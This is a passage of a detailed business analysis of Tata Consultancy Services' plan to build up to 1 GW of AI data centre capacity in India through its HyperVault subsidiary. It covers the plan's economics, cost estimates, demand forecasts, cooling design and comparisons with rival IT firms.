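# Tata Consultancy Services' move into AI data centres and its HyperVault business

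## TCS before the plan, and how a data centre business works

HyperVault is the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company. In October 2025, TCS decided to build up to 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity in India for artificial intelligence (AI). Until then it had made nearly all its money by selling its employees' work, which required few buildings or machines. A data centre company spends heavily before it has any income and then collects rent for many years. Most of the questions about HyperVault, including those about its returns and its dependence on a few tenants, arise from this difference.

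### A company that sells work

TCS was founded in 1968 and belongs to the Tata Group, a conglomerate that also makes steel and cars and generates electricity. The group's holding company, Tata Sons, owned 71.74% of TCS's shares on 31 March 2026, according to TCS's audited accounts. TCS employed 598,056 people at the end of September 2026, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).

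Clients hire TCS to write software, to keep old systems running or replace them, and to take over routine office processes. Banks, insurers and other financial firms are the largest group of clients and brought in $11.6 billion of TCS's $30.0 billion in revenue for FY26. Indian companies' financial years end on 31 March and are named after the calendar year in which they end, so FY26 ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the second quarter of FY27 was July to September 2026. Half of the FY26 revenue came from the Americas, a third from Europe and 6% from India. No client accounted for as much as 10% of revenue.

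TCS charges clients in two main ways. Under a time-and-material contract, the client pays for the hours or units of work delivered. Under a fixed-price contract, TCS agrees on a sum in advance, and gains if the job takes fewer hours than expected or loses if it takes more. Salaries are the main cost in both cases. Of $23.0 billion in expenses in FY26, $17.6 billion went to employees and another $1.65 billion to outside consultants. Depreciation and amortisation, the yearly charge for the ageing of assets, came to $626 million, less than 3% of the total. TCS had 584,519 employees at the end of that year, according to its results release (TCS, 2026). That works out to about $51,000 in revenue and $30,000 in employee cost per employee.

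Growth in such a business takes little capital. For a new project TCS needs people, desks and laptops, and clients pay fairly soon. TCS reported receivables of 75 days, roughly the average wait for payment, in its *Earnings Conference Call* (2025) of 9 October. In FY26 it spent $424 million, or 1.4% of revenue, on property and equipment. Its balance sheet listed no borrowings, but it did include $1.2 billion in lease liabilities, against $4.9 billion in cash, bank deposits and current investments.

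Low capital needs also help explain TCS's very high return on equity (ROE), which is yearly profit divided by shareholders' funds. In FY25, TCS made a profit of $5.74 billion on $11.34 billion of shareholders' funds, an ROE of 51%. For FY26, a year with restructuring and legal charges, the same calculation gives 48%. An analyst on the October call described TCS's approach up to then as "asset light" and asked what had prompted the change. Samir Seksaria, the chief financial officer, conceded on the same call that a data centre business would have a low ROE because it is capital-intensive.

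### Where the cash goes

TCS earns more cash than it reinvests and gives most of the surplus to shareholders. On an investor call on 31 October 2025, Seksaria said that TCS had typically paid out 80% to 100% of its free cash flow (the cash left from operations after investment) over the previous five or six years, and that this range remained the target (TCS, 2025). According to *Financial capital*, a chapter of its annual report, TCS has declared a dividend every quarter since it listed and has made five offers to buy back its own shares. Dividends for FY26 came to Rs 110 a share, including a special dividend of Rs 46.

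Indian companies state large sums in crore. One crore is ten million, so Rs 1 crore is 10 million rupees. Revenue for FY26 was Rs 267,021 crore in TCS's *Directors Report*, which is 2.67 trillion rupees, and $30.0 billion in the dollar accounts. The two figures imply about 89 rupees to the dollar, which makes Rs 1 crore worth roughly $112,000. (Indian texts place the commas differently and print the same number as 2,67,021.)

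The definition of free cash flow matters a good deal once a company starts to build data centres. If it means operating cash flow less spending on property, equipment and intangible assets such as software, the dividends that TCS paid were 93% of free cash flow in FY25 and 78% in FY26, slightly under the range. TCS also spent $748 million on buying companies in FY26, and subtracting that too raises the year's share to 89%. Seksaria defined free cash flow as cash flow "after all investments we typically make". On that reading, TCS would subtract money for HyperVault before applying the percentage, so it could pay smaller dividends and stay within its range. Tata Sons would lose the most from smaller dividends, since its holding entitled it to about $3.2 billion of the $4.4 billion that TCS paid in FY26.

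### How a colocation business works

A data centre is a building for computers, storage and networking equipment. In colocation, the business HyperVault entered, the operator rents out space with power and cooling, and customers install their own computers. Sify Infinit Spaces, an Indian colocation company, filed a *Draft Red Herring Prospectus* (2025) for a planned share sale. The prospectus lists lease rentals, power and cross-connects among the company's sources of revenue. Cross-connects are cables that join a tenant's machines to another tenant's or to an outside network.

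A data centre operator first looks for land near fibre-optic lines and a part of the grid with spare power, and it needs several permits before it can build. It then needs a grid connection. A large data centre can draw as much electricity as a city, and its tenants expect uninterrupted power. Deepesh Nanda, who answered the engineering questions on the TCS investor call, described lines from two different substations, plus the company's own generation and large batteries.

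The operator then puts up the building and fits it with transformers, switchgear, backup batteries, chillers and pumps. Nanda aimed to complete construction within 18 months of the land becoming available. Kawaljeet Saluja, the Kotak analyst who moderated the call, said the shell lasts about 30 years but the batteries have a very short life. Nanda expected power equipment to last at least 25 years and the site to need no major overhaul before year 15.

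The operator has to pay bills and interest before it receives any rent, so it matters a great deal when the tenant signs. In developed markets, Saluja said, the big cloud companies sign before construction starts. In India they choose a location but don't sign a firm contract until the operator has all its approvals, so the operator bears the early risk. Saluja asked whether TCS expected contracts of nine years with a six-year renewal or three terms of six years. Seksaria said only that they would be long-term, as TCS had not yet signed any.

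Once the tenant has moved in, it pays rent for the capacity and pays for the electricity it uses. Nanda said that an operator typically earns a rental yield plus a margin on the power, and passes on networking costs without a profit. Saluja doubted the margin on power, because most Indian contracts with large cloud companies pass on electricity at cost too. Nanda replied that TCS could offer a power mix with a large share of renewables, which would cost less than grid power and leave room for a margin. He called this a directional answer. TCS would earn that margin only if tenants let it keep part of the saving, and large tenants bargain hard, so rent is the safer source of income.

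### Who pays for the chips

A passive data centre consists of the land, the building, the power supply and the cooling. The active layer consists of the servers, the AI chips and the networking between them. A colocation operator supplies electricity and cooling roughly up to the cabinet, and the tenant owns the machines inside it. K Krithivasan, TCS's chief executive, described this arrangement on the earnings call of 9 October 2025, saying that TCS would provide the passive components and tenants would bring their own computing and storage.

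The tenant therefore buys the chips and bears the loss when newer ones make them obsolete. A company that owned the active layer would probably have to replace it more than once before the passive part needed its first major overhaul. Seksaria cited capital cost and the need to refresh technology as considerations on the active side, though he left room for separate deals with particular customers. On its HyperVault web page, TCS describes starting with infrastructure and later moving towards computing services, so the boundary may shift.

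Hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own some of their data centres and rent others. Mangesh Sathe, TCS's chief strategy officer, expected them to do the same in India. An anchor customer is a tenant that commits to most of a phase, which justifies building it. For example, it might sign for 80 megawatts of a 100-megawatt building and leave the rest for smaller tenants. Seksaria expected the anchor customer to be either a hyperscaler or an AI company, with the remaining space open to Indian businesses and the state. An anchor customer makes a building easier to finance, but it also ties most of the building's income to the health of one company. By contrast, no client brings in as much as a tenth of the revenue of TCS's services business.

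### Megawatts, racks and cooling

Operators measure a data centre's capacity in electrical power, because a building usually runs out of power and cooling before it runs out of floor space. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts (kW), and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Capacity figures normally count only the power available to the computers. Sify's first data centre, which opened at Vashi in Mumbai in 2000, had 0.38 MW, according to a company brochure (Sify, 2026). By June 2025 Sify Infinit Spaces had 188.04 MW at 14 sites. Nanda said AI demand comes in multiples of 100 MW, so a single AI tenant may want more than half of the capacity Sify built in 25 years.

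Capacity figures can also refer to different stages. Sify Infinit Spaces defines "built" capacity as all the power it could sell to customers, and "operational" capacity as only the power customers have contracted for. Neither figure includes capacity that a company has only announced.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computers use, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the power goes to the computers. A site with 100 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.5 draws 150 MW, and most of the extra 50 MW goes to cooling. Nanda put the PUE of India's air-cooled data centres at 1.45 to 1.6, and TCS wants a lower figure for HyperVault.

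Rack density is the power used by one cabinet, or rack, of computers. Saluja thought racks of 10 to 12 kW were enough for most purposes other than heavy AI work. One megawatt powers 100 racks of 10 kW, but fewer than eight racks of 130 kW, the highest density Sify advertises.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and denser racks are harder to cool. Air cooling, which blows chilled air through the cabinets, works well for ordinary racks. For racks of 20 to 50 kW, Sify offers a rear-door heat exchanger, a liquid-filled coil in the cabinet door that cools the air on its way out. Its densest racks need full liquid cooling. TCS chose direct-to-chip cooling for HyperVault, in which coolant runs through metal plates that sit on the chips. Liquid cooling lowers the PUE but raises construction costs. Nanda gave a range of Rs 35 crore to Rs 45 crore per MW before interest, or about $4 million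 to $5 million, with sites that rely mainly on liquid cooling near the top.

### The two businesses compared

| | IT services | Colocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital needed | Little: property and equipment took 1.4% of TCS's revenue in FY26 | About $4 million to $5 million per MW, most of it before any rent |
| Length of contract | Mixed: 44% of TCS's contracted work falls due within a year | Long: first terms of perhaps six to nine years, then renewals |
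| Source of profit | Fees minus salaries | Rent, and possibly a margin on power, minus interest and upkeep |
| Main risk | Clients cut the work or need fewer people for it | The tenant leaves or fails while the debt remains |

The 44% refers to $23.6 billion of work under contract in March 2026 and excludes time-and-material contracts, among others. Clients can also end or shrink the contracts it covers.

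The two businesses also differ in whether they raise money from shareholders or return it to them. In its October 2025 prospectus, Sify Infinit Spaces proposed to raise up to Rs 2,500 crore by issuing new shares. It would spend Rs 1,325 crore of that on three more towers in Chennai and Mumbai and use Rs 600 crore to repay loans. In the same month, TCS's board approved an interim dividend of Rs 11 a share, or about Rs 3,980 crore on 3.6 billion shares.

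IT services and data centre businesses also behave differently when they lose a large customer. One of TCS's big programmes in India ended in FY26, and the company's Indian revenue fell from $2.6 billion to $1.8 billion. Its spending on equipment and software licences also fell by almost $0.9 billion, presumably largely because that programme ended. Its operating margin, excluding one-off charges, rose to 25%, the highest in four years. A data centre operator that loses its anchor customer still has to pay the same interest and maintain most of the same equipment until it finds another.

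## The decision of 2025 and the reasons for it

TCS announced its data centre plan on 9 October 2025, together with the results of a weak quarter. The idea seems to have come at least partly from its parent, Tata Sons. Surendar, Bardia and Sood (2025) reported in *Why TCS is pouring billions into data centres* that N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs both companies, had asked senior TCS executives in April 2025 to explore the business. On TCS's investor call of 31 October, Seksaria said only that management had evaluated the idea and taken it to the board, which was receptive. The two accounts are compatible, and the companies were close in any case. Sathe, TCS's strategy chief, had joined that year from Tata Sons, where he had supported the chairman's office.

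On 9 October the board approved a new subsidiary, later named HyperVault, to build up to 1 GW of capacity in India. Krithivasan set out the terms on TCS's earnings call that evening. TCS would build in phases over five to seven years, at about $1 billion for every 150 MW, using debt and equity, with partners providing some of the equity. He expected spending to be spread fairly evenly, but said TCS would build faster if demand rose. Seksaria expected the first revenue in 18 to 24 months. Krithivasan called the data centres "sovereign", meaning that they would all be in India and customers' data and computing would stay there.

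The 1 GW of capacity was a target. On 9 October TCS had neither a tenant nor an equity partner, and three weeks later Nanda was still looking at land in several cities, including Navi Mumbai and Hyderabad.

### Why the reported price varies

At $1 billion per 150 MW, 1 GW costs $6.67 billion. Outlook Business' *TCS Announces 1-GW Data Centre Plan with $6.5 billion Investment* made this calculation and reported the result as "over" $6.5 billion. PTI's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025) gave the same figure. An Investec analyst on the earnings call also put the total at around $6.5 billion, and Krithivasan did not correct the figure.

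The day after the announcement, Converge Digest's *TCS Commits $6–7 Billion to Build 1 GW of AI Data Center* (2025) gave a range in its headline, while Bardia's *TCS prepares for big pivot to AI, data centres* (2025) gave a minimum of $6 billion. On 31 October Saluja put the cost of 1 GW at $6 billion to $7 billion, and Seksaria confirmed it. "Up to $7 billion" is the top of that range. The differences come from rounding, and the plan did not change between these reports.

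All these figures include money from lenders and partners, so TCS's own share would be smaller. An HSBC analyst on the earnings call said comparable projects elsewhere cost almost $20 billion per gigawatt. The tenants' chips and servers, which the TCS figures leave out, probably explain most of the gap.

### A weak quarter

TCS's revenue for July to September 2025 was $7.47 billion, 2.66% less than a year earlier. Bardia noted that this was the first time TCS's revenue had fallen year on year in a fiscal second quarter. Revenue rose 2.4% in rupees, but only because the rupee had weakened. At constant exchange rates it fell 3.3%, according to TCS's quarterly fact sheet (2025).

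TCS's revenue in India fell by a third, or about $250 million, which was more than the $204 million fall in the company's total revenue. India's share of the total dropped from 8.9% to 5.8%. PTI attributed the fall largely to lost revenue from BSNL, the state-owned telecom company, whose large contract with TCS had wound down. Revenue from the rest of the world was roughly flat, up 0.7% in dollars and down about 0.4% at constant exchange rates.

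Profit held up because spending on equipment fell along with the BSNL revenue, and net income before severance costs rose by 3%. However, Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat* reported five consecutive quarters of stagnation, with revenue in the last four below the $7.67 billion of the September 2024 quarter.

TCS was also cutting jobs. In July it had announced that it would lay off about 12,000 people, or 2% of its staff. By the end of September it had laid off about half that number, mostly middle and senior employees whose skills, it said, no longer matched its needs. Resignations and dismissals for poor performance also reduced the workforce, which fell by 19,755 in three months to 593,314. Severance cost Rs 1,135 crore, or $129 million.

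### Does India need the space?

Management explained the plan on the two October calls, mostly in answer to analysts who asked why a services company would want data centres. Krithivasan called unmet demand the most important reason. On 9 October he said India had only 1.2 GW of data centre capacity, that demand could grow almost tenfold in five to six years, and that companies had committed to build only 5 to 6 GW. On 31 October Sathe gave a current figure of 1.5 GW and expected 10 to 12 GW within five to seven years.

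KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) supports Sathe's starting figure, putting India's capacity at 1.5 GW in FY25 and 1.9 GW in FY26. His forecast requires capacity to grow by between 31% and 52% a year, depending on which ends of his ranges are used. This is ambitious but within the range of recent growth, which KPMG's figures imply was 67% in FY25 and 27% in FY26.

Others with an interest in the market expected much less. In July 2026 HCLTech (2026), a rival IT company, forecast 5 to 7 GW by 2030. According to Outlook Business' *Tata Communications Eyeing to Team Up with TCS*, Amur Lakshminarayanan, chief executive of TCS's sister company Tata Communications, expected demand to double in five years. That would take India to only about 3 GW.

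The size of the gap depends almost entirely on which forecast is right. If demand reaches 12 GW and other companies build the 5 to 6 GW they have committed to, about 6 GW is left for newcomers. Under HCLTech's forecast the gap is at most 2 GW and could be zero, and under Lakshminarayanan's forecast India would have too much capacity. Companies often build less than they announce, which would leave more room for TCS. But a market that looks this short of supply attracts more builders, and Reliance and Adani had already announced 4 GW together.

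Similar demand figures appeared in 2026 with little new evidence to support them. NDTV's *TCS plans India's own world's largest AI data centre* (2026) cited unnamed industry estimates of growth beyond 10 GW by 2030. People Matters, reporting on Krithivasan's interview with Bloomberg, gave a figure of about 10 GW and described it as AI capacity, whereas Sathe's forecast covered all types of data centre.

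TCS wanted mainly AI tenants. Nanda said that AI made up 2% to 4% of the load in India's data centres, against 10% to 15% worldwide, and Sathe expected India to move towards the global share. Even at that share, AI would account for only 1 to 1.8 GW of a 10 to 12 GW total, so TCS would need more than half of the country's AI load to fill 1 GW. Sathe expected the share to keep rising as AI chips replace ordinary processors and governments seek their own AI capacity. If it does not, TCS will have to fill part of its space with ordinary computing.

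Customers had shown interest in TCS's data centres but made no commitments. On 9 October Krithivasan listed "the demand commitment we could get" among the attractions of the business, but when another analyst asked about this later in the call, he replied, "I did not say demand commitment." Nanda said on 31 October that TCS would build only against firm demand, but when Saluja pressed him, he described enquiries and active interest. The rule is still a sensible protection, because if TCS keeps to it, a wrong forecast will leave it with a smaller business than it planned rather than with empty buildings.

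### Rent, relationships and services

Krithivasan's second argument was that data centres bring stable annuity revenue, meaning regular payments fixed for years ahead. TCS had just lost a third of its Indian revenue when one contract ended, so such payments would be welcome. But it already signs long contracts, such as the seven-year, $647 million agreement with Tryg, a Scandinavian insurer, that it announced in the same quarter. The main difference is that rent doesn't depend on how many hours people work, so AI tools that shorten the work can't reduce it. Krithivasan's claim that the business "guarantees" such revenue was too strong, because TCS had not signed a lease.

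He also expected data centres to bring TCS closer to hyperscalers and AI companies. Hyperscalers buy services from TCS and also work with it to sell cloud products to other businesses. Saluja doubted that one relationship would help the other, because the people at a hyperscaler who choose data centres are not the people who deal with TCS on services. Sathe answered that senior leaders on both sides were making the connections and that the other companies were forthcoming. Senior involvement is plausible for contracts of this size, but in October 2025 TCS could not point to a customer that had bought more services because of the data centre plan.

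The argument about services went further. Aarthi Subramanian, the chief operating officer, said that owning infrastructure would give TCS a part in every layer of AI, from the building up to the applications. Sathe gave more practical examples:

- TCS could install and connect the tenants' machines, since large foreign companies may lack the staff for this in India.
- It could help AI companies find Indian customers and develop applications for them.
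- It could use some of the space for SovereignSecure Cloud, a cloud service for Indian clients that it had launched earlier in 2025.
- It could sell what it learned as a service to data centre builders in other countries.

Most of this work doesn't require TCS to own a data centre. Infosys, its closest Indian rival, told investors in 2026 that it was the AI partner of 15 of its 25 largest clients in energy, utilities and resources, and that it had helped an electricity provider decide where to strengthen its grid for data centres. Krishna quoted these remarks in *Indian IT takes an interest in data*, a newsletter from the stockbroker Zerodha. Ownership may help TCS win work inside its own buildings, but that is a narrower benefit. TCS's existing clients won't bring the data centres much business either. Krithivasan said he did not expect overseas customers, who provide 94% of TCS's revenue,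 to place their systems in India.

### Help from the Tata Group, and the sale of 2016

Krithivasan pointed out that other Tata companies work in power, real estate and project management, and Subramanian also mentioned Tata Communications, which runs telecom networks. TCS had never built data centres on this scale, so the group's experience was useful. Nanda had held senior jobs at Tata Power.

It is less clear that TCS would get better terms than anyone else. Nanda said TCS would put all the main contracts out to competitive bidding, and that Tata Communications would be one of several bidders for the networking. This protects TCS's other shareholders, who would lose if TCS overpaid a sister company, but it also means a rival could buy many of the same things at similar prices. The group's knowledge of Indian power and construction is therefore probably worth more to TCS than any discount.

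The Tata Group had owned data centres before. In 2016 Tata Communications sold 74% of its data centre business to a unit of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, for $634 million, which implies a value of about $860 million for the whole business. Three of the data centres were in Singapore and the rest were in India. Surendar and colleagues write that Tata Communications considered the business "non-core" and had sold the remaining 26% by 2024, although Outlook Business still listed that stake among Tata Communications' holdings after TCS's announcement.

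It is unclear from the term "non-core" whether the data centres earned too little or Tata Communications wanted the money for something else. The sale is weak evidence against TCS's plan, particularly since the market has changed so much. According to KPMG, all of India had about 300 MW of data centre capacity in FY19, three years after the sale. But the sale weakens the claim that data centres are a natural business for the group, because in 2016 a Tata company that already had networks, sites and customers chose to sell.

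### Spare cash and the five pillars

Seksaria said TCS had held surplus funds for a long time, and critics attacked it both for spending them and for not spending them. Others had thought the company conservative, and he described the data centre plan as a bet the board was willing to take. At the end of September 2025, TCS had $6.3 billion in invested funds, almost enough to pay for the whole gigawatt.

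The cash explains why TCS could afford the plan but not why it chose data centres. It could have paid the money out to shareholders, as it usually did, or bought other companies. On the day it announced the data centre plan, it also bought ListEngage, an American marketing technology consultancy, for $72.8 million. Surendar and colleagues pointed out that the gigawatt of capacity would cost more than all the acquisitions TCS had made in two decades. TCS also planned to borrow and bring in partners rather than use up its cash. Krithivasan said the company had looked at several opportunities and found this one the most attractive, but he did not name the others.

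Executives also presented data centres as part of a larger AI strategy. On 9 October Krithivasan said that TCS wanted to become the world's largest AI-led technology services company, and named five "pillars" for its investment. The first four were the use of AI inside TCS, services that combine people with AI, staff training, and AI projects for clients. The fifth was a broader role in the AI industry, which included data centres, partnerships and acquisitions. Sathe later said that TCS could not meet its aspirations without data centres.

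TCS's stated aim is to lead in services, but rent from a data centre would not make it a larger services company. An analyst from BNP Paribas asked how TCS would measure "largest", and Krithivasan admitted that he did not have a single metric. Without one, almost any investment in AI can count as progress. Infrastructure had been the last pillar of the strategy, but by September 2026 Krithivasan was calling it "Infrastructure-to-Intelligence", according to The Pioneer's *TCS's HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026).

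### What outsiders inferred

Malvania (2025), in *TCS AI data centre play divides analysts sharply*, reported that brokerages disagreed about the plan from the start. HDFC Securities thought it suited the company's vision. Others looked for motives that management had not mentioned. Krishna called it a defensive move, arguing that TCS was unlikely to build its own large language model and so tried instead to supply some of the growing computing power that AI companies will need.

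AI threatens outsourcing because it reduces the work needed for a given task. Subramanian said on 9 October that savings in software engineering started at 10% to 15% and could reach 20% to 25%. Krithivasan accepted that clients would receive part of the savings on each project, but he expected them to commission more and larger projects. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, said in 2025 that productivity gains had freed up a good number of staff, not all of whom were easy to redeploy. Zerodha's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* presented his remarks as a sign of trouble for the whole industry.

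When asked whether AI was already holding back growth, Krithivasan talked about the economy and his confidence in TCS's AI work. He never presented data centres as insurance against a decline in services. The outsiders' reading is plausible because TCS chose the plan when its growth had stopped and its share price was under pressure. The shares had lagged those of Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro since Krithivasan became chief executive in 2023, according to the Reuters Breakingviews columnist Dutta. But slow growth would give TCS a reason to try many things, and nobody outside the company has produced evidence that slow growth was the deciding factor.

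Data centres would be slow and partial insurance. On 31 October Seksaria expected the first revenue around FY27 or FY28, and TCS would not yet say how much a megawatt would bring in. Krishna's description also needs correcting, because TCS planned to own none of the chips. It would gain from the growth of AI only through more leases and perhaps higher rents.

### What other Indian IT companies chose

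None of TCS's main Indian rivals followed it into AI data centres at first. Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra all limited themselves to adding AI to their existing services, according to Bardia (2025) in *TCS alone among peers to chart data centre AI path*. Infosys concentrated on AI for large businesses, HCLTech on products based on its own intellectual property, and Tech Mahindra on AI models for national use.

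Infosys was the clearest about avoiding heavy investment. It was keeping an asset-light approach to AI, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Infosys Holds Back from Calling Out AI Revenue Despite Strong 9% Growth*. Infosys owns some conventional data centres but had announced none for AI when Krishna wrote about its investor day in 2026. Its revenue grew 8.6% in the September quarter of 2025, faster than TCS's, so it had less reason to look for a new line of business.

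HCLTech later changed its mind, announcing on 13 July 2026 that it would invest up to Rs 3,500 crore in AI data centres, with the potential to reach 50 MW. Vijayakumar gave reasons similar to TCS's, citing demand for AI, short supply, the wish for digital sovereignty, and a benefit to HCLTech's services. His agreement gives TCS's case some support, though HCLTech faced the same pressure on its outsourcing work and may have had the same unstated motives. HCLTech also committed to far less, since 50 MW is a twentieth of TCS's target.

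Eleven days later HCLTech (2026) chose Bhubaneswar, in the eastern state of Odisha, for its first site, with the state government and the Indian AI company Sarvam as partners. The planned outlay is Rs 14,257 crore, including state aid. That is about four times the investment HCLTech had announced earlier in the month, so most of the money will presumably have to come from others.

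## What TCS planned to build, and what it would cost and earn

On TCS's investor call of 31 October 2025, Seksaria said the company would build in phases of 100 to 200 MW, so 1 GW would take five to ten phases. Each phase would be two to four times the size of HCLTech's whole project. Nanda, who gave most of the technical details on the call, said TCS would build to suit each customer, so his figures are targets that could change from one tenant to another.

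### Racks for AI

Nanda wanted racks that use between 50 and 180 kW, with an upper band of around 370 kW and an average of 240 kW. To reach that average, almost a third of the racks would have to use 370 kW even if all the others used 180 kW, and the 370 kW racks would take nearly half of the site's power. TCS's shareholder letters of 2026 later gave a less specific figure of above 160 kW per rack, according to Particle.news' *TCS Details Next Phase of AI Shift With India High-Density Data Centers*.

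A computing load of 100 MW fits into about 417 racks of 240 kW each, compared with 10,000 racks of 10 kW each. An AI building can therefore be much smaller for the same power, but each rack needs far heavier cabling and cooling.

Saluja asked whether TCS needed such dense racks. He thought they were mainly useful for training large language models, which means building them from data. Nanda replied that international AI companies were already asking for this kind of space. Sathe said the building should also suit inference, which means running a finished model for users, and that he could not predict whether training or inference would be larger.

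A company can train a model almost anywhere that has enough cheap power, so India would compete with many other countries for that work, but inference for Indian users benefits from being done nearby. Sathe said at TCS's December analyst day that AI companies expected to use India for inference by default, and that TCS was asking them to consider it for training too (TCS, 2025). He added that hyperscalers wanted a new AI site to work closely with their ordinary data centres in the region. This limits where TCS can build for them, because distance adds delay.

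### Cooling and power

Liquid would remove at least 70% of the heat and air would remove the rest. In a direct-to-chip system, cold plates take heat from the processors, but other parts of the server still warm the air around them. If the 70-30 split applied to every rack, air would have to remove 72 kW from a 240 kW rack, more than the 50 kW limit of the rear-door coolers Sify offers. The split is therefore probably an average for the site, with liquid removing a larger share of the heat from the densest racks.

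Nanda expected this design to bring the PUE down to between 1.25 and 1.3. With 100 MW of computers running at full load, such a site compares with India's air-cooled data centres as follows:

| | TCS's design | Air-cooled site in India |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.25 to 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 |
| Power for computers | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Power for cooling and other overhead | 25 to 30 MW | 45 to 60 MW |
| Total drawn | 125 to 130 MW | 145 to 160 MW |

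The saving is 15 to 35 MW for every 100 MW of computing. It may be smaller in the first years, since some of the cooling equipment has to run even when the building is partly empty, which tends to raise PUE.

TCS planned to combine its two grid connections with its own generation and batteries, and Nanda thought India had an advantage here. He said developers in Western markets were generating power on site because they couldn't get grid connections, whereas India's grid was available and had become much more reliable. TCS's own generation would therefore only need to supplement the grid. On its HyperVault page, TCS describes a mix of renewable and conventional power that would move towards fully green power over time, but it gives no date.

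Nanda described the reliability standard as "Tier 3 plus". In a Tier 3 data centre, staff can service any part of the power or cooling system without shutting down the computers. A Tier 4 site must also keep running through an unexpected failure, which requires more duplicate equipment and costs more. Nanda said customers were asking for a level between the two.

Duplicate equipment also lasts longer. Nanda explained that wear depends on operating hours rather than calendar years, and machines that share the work with spares each run for fewer hours. This was partly why he expected no major overhaul before year 15.

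### When construction would start

In December, Seksaria was more specific about the rule of building only when demand was firm, saying that TCS would lock in an anchor customer when it invested. According to The Pioneer's September 2026 report on the Hyderabad campus, construction there would also follow customer demand.

The rule still leaves TCS with some risk, because it may have to pay for land and permits before a hyperscaler signs. TCS would also have to find tenants for any space the anchor customer didn't take.

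At Nanda's target of 18 months per phase, building 1 GW one phase at a time would take seven and a half years with 200 MW phases, or fifteen years with 100 MW phases. To reach 1 GW in five to seven years, TCS would have to work on several phases at once, so it would need several large tenants within a few years or one tenant that kept expanding.

Saluja suggested that the first revenue would come towards the end of FY28 or in FY29. Seksaria answered that TCS should "technically" get it "around the FY27-28 mark". He probably meant FY28, the year from April 2027 to March 2028, because Indians often write a single financial year this way. That fits the estimate he gave on TCS's October earnings call, which was 18 to 24 months from the founding of the subsidiary.

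The first project was to be a 120 MW facility in Navi Mumbai that would open in 18 months, according to Kotak Neo's *TCS Looks to Rope In TPG for $2 Billion AI Data Centre*. The schedule was tight, because even if TCS had owned a site on the day of the investor call, 18 months of construction would have lasted until the end of April 2027. To earn any rent in FY28, TCS had to start building by about September 2026.

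### Two different prices for a gigawatt

Nanda put TCS's cost near the top of his range of Rs 35 crore to Rs 45 crore per MW. At Rs 45 crore per MW and 89 rupees to the dollar, a 100 MW phase would cost Rs 4,500 crore (about $500 million) and 1 GW would cost Rs 45,000 crore ($5.1 billion).

Seksaria confirmed a figure of $6 billion to $7 billion on the same call. That equals about Rs 53,000 crore to Rs 62,000 crore, which is Rs 8,000 crore to Rs 17,000 crore more than Nanda's figure implies. Nobody on the call asked about the difference, and management did not explain it.

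Nanda's figure left out interest during construction, but this interest is too small to explain the gap. If TCS borrowed 70% of the cost at 9% a year and drew the loan evenly over 18 months, the interest would come to about Rs 2 crore per MW, while the gap is Rs 8 crore to Rs 17 crore. Land, power lines to the site, TCS's own power generation and a reserve for cost overruns could make up the rest, since Nanda did not say which of these he had included. Rising prices over a programme of five to seven years could also contribute.

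The two men may also have been counting megawatts differently. If Nanda's Rs 45 crore was for each megawatt the whole site draws, 1 GW of computing at a PUE of 1.3 would cost Rs 58,500 crore, or $6.6 billion, almost exactly what it would cost at Krithivasan's rate of $1 billion per 150 MW. But the match could be a coincidence, since operators usually quote costs per megawatt available to the computers.

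The cost of a single phase was also unclear. Saluja calculated a cost of $600 million to $1 billion for a phase of 100 to 200 MW, and Seksaria agreed. But at $6 billion to $7 billion per gigawatt, a 200 MW phase would cost $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion.

Liquid cooling accounts for much of the Rs 10 crore difference between the top and bottom of Nanda's range. It saves 0.15 to 0.35 MW of overhead for every megawatt of computing. At an assumed electricity price of Rs 7 per kilowatt-hour, this is worth Rs 0.9 crore to Rs 2.1 crore a year at full load, so the extra Rs 10 crore would take roughly five to eleven years to recover. If the tenant paid the electricity bill, the tenant would get the saving, and TCS would benefit only by charging a higher rent. Nanda said the revenue from such a building would reflect its higher cost. A tenant with 240 kW racks would need liquid cooling anyway, because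 air alone can't cool them.

### What the tenant has to buy

TCS's $6 billion to $7 billion per gigawatt covers a passive data centre, which doesn't include the computers. Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building AI data centres with partners, had a target in 2025 of $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt including the chips. TCS's figure is 12% to 14% of that. The comparison is rough because Stargate's first sites were in the United States, where construction costs more than in India. Even so, a tenant that filled a TCS building with the latest AI chips would probably spend several times as much on computers as TCS spent on the building.

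Some other headline figures are harder to use because it is unclear what they include. In November 2025 Business Standard (2025) reported that Google would invest $15 billion over five years in a 1 GW AI data centre in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. That is more than twice TCS's figure but less than a third of Stargate's. Google may have counted only part of the computing equipment, or only the first years of spending. The HSBC analyst also didn't say what his figure of almost $20 billion included.

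The passive model therefore lets TCS enter the AI business for a small part of the total cost, but it also limits what TCS can earn. A company that owns the chips can sell computing by the hour and charge more when chips are scarce, while TCS would collect rent agreed years earlier. The tenant's spending does give TCS some protection, because a company with billions of dollars of machines in a building can't easily move them, at least until it is time to replace them.

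### Rent, power and networking

Analysts asked for the revenue per megawatt on both October calls, and management answered each time that it was too early. Nanda described the business only as one with a "relatively high" EBITDA margin. (EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so it leaves out the main costs of owning a data centre.)

Besides the rent, Nanda was counting on a margin from cheap renewable power. Saluja objected that a hyperscaler would already have accounted for the mix of power sources in its contract. He then asked about wheeling charges, the fees a distributor collects for carrying power from a wind or solar farm to the customer, which might use up the saving. Nanda replied that he was comparing the full cost of power delivered to the data centre and that TCS's mix would still be cheaper.

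If his estimate is right, this answers the question about wheeling charges, but not the objection about contracts. The amounts are modest in any case. A site with 100 MW of computers at full load and a PUE of 1.25 uses about 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If TCS kept half a rupee per kilowatt-hour, it would earn about Rs 55 crore a year, or Rs 0.55 crore per MW. This would usefully add to the rent, but the rent would have to be many times larger, as the next calculation shows.

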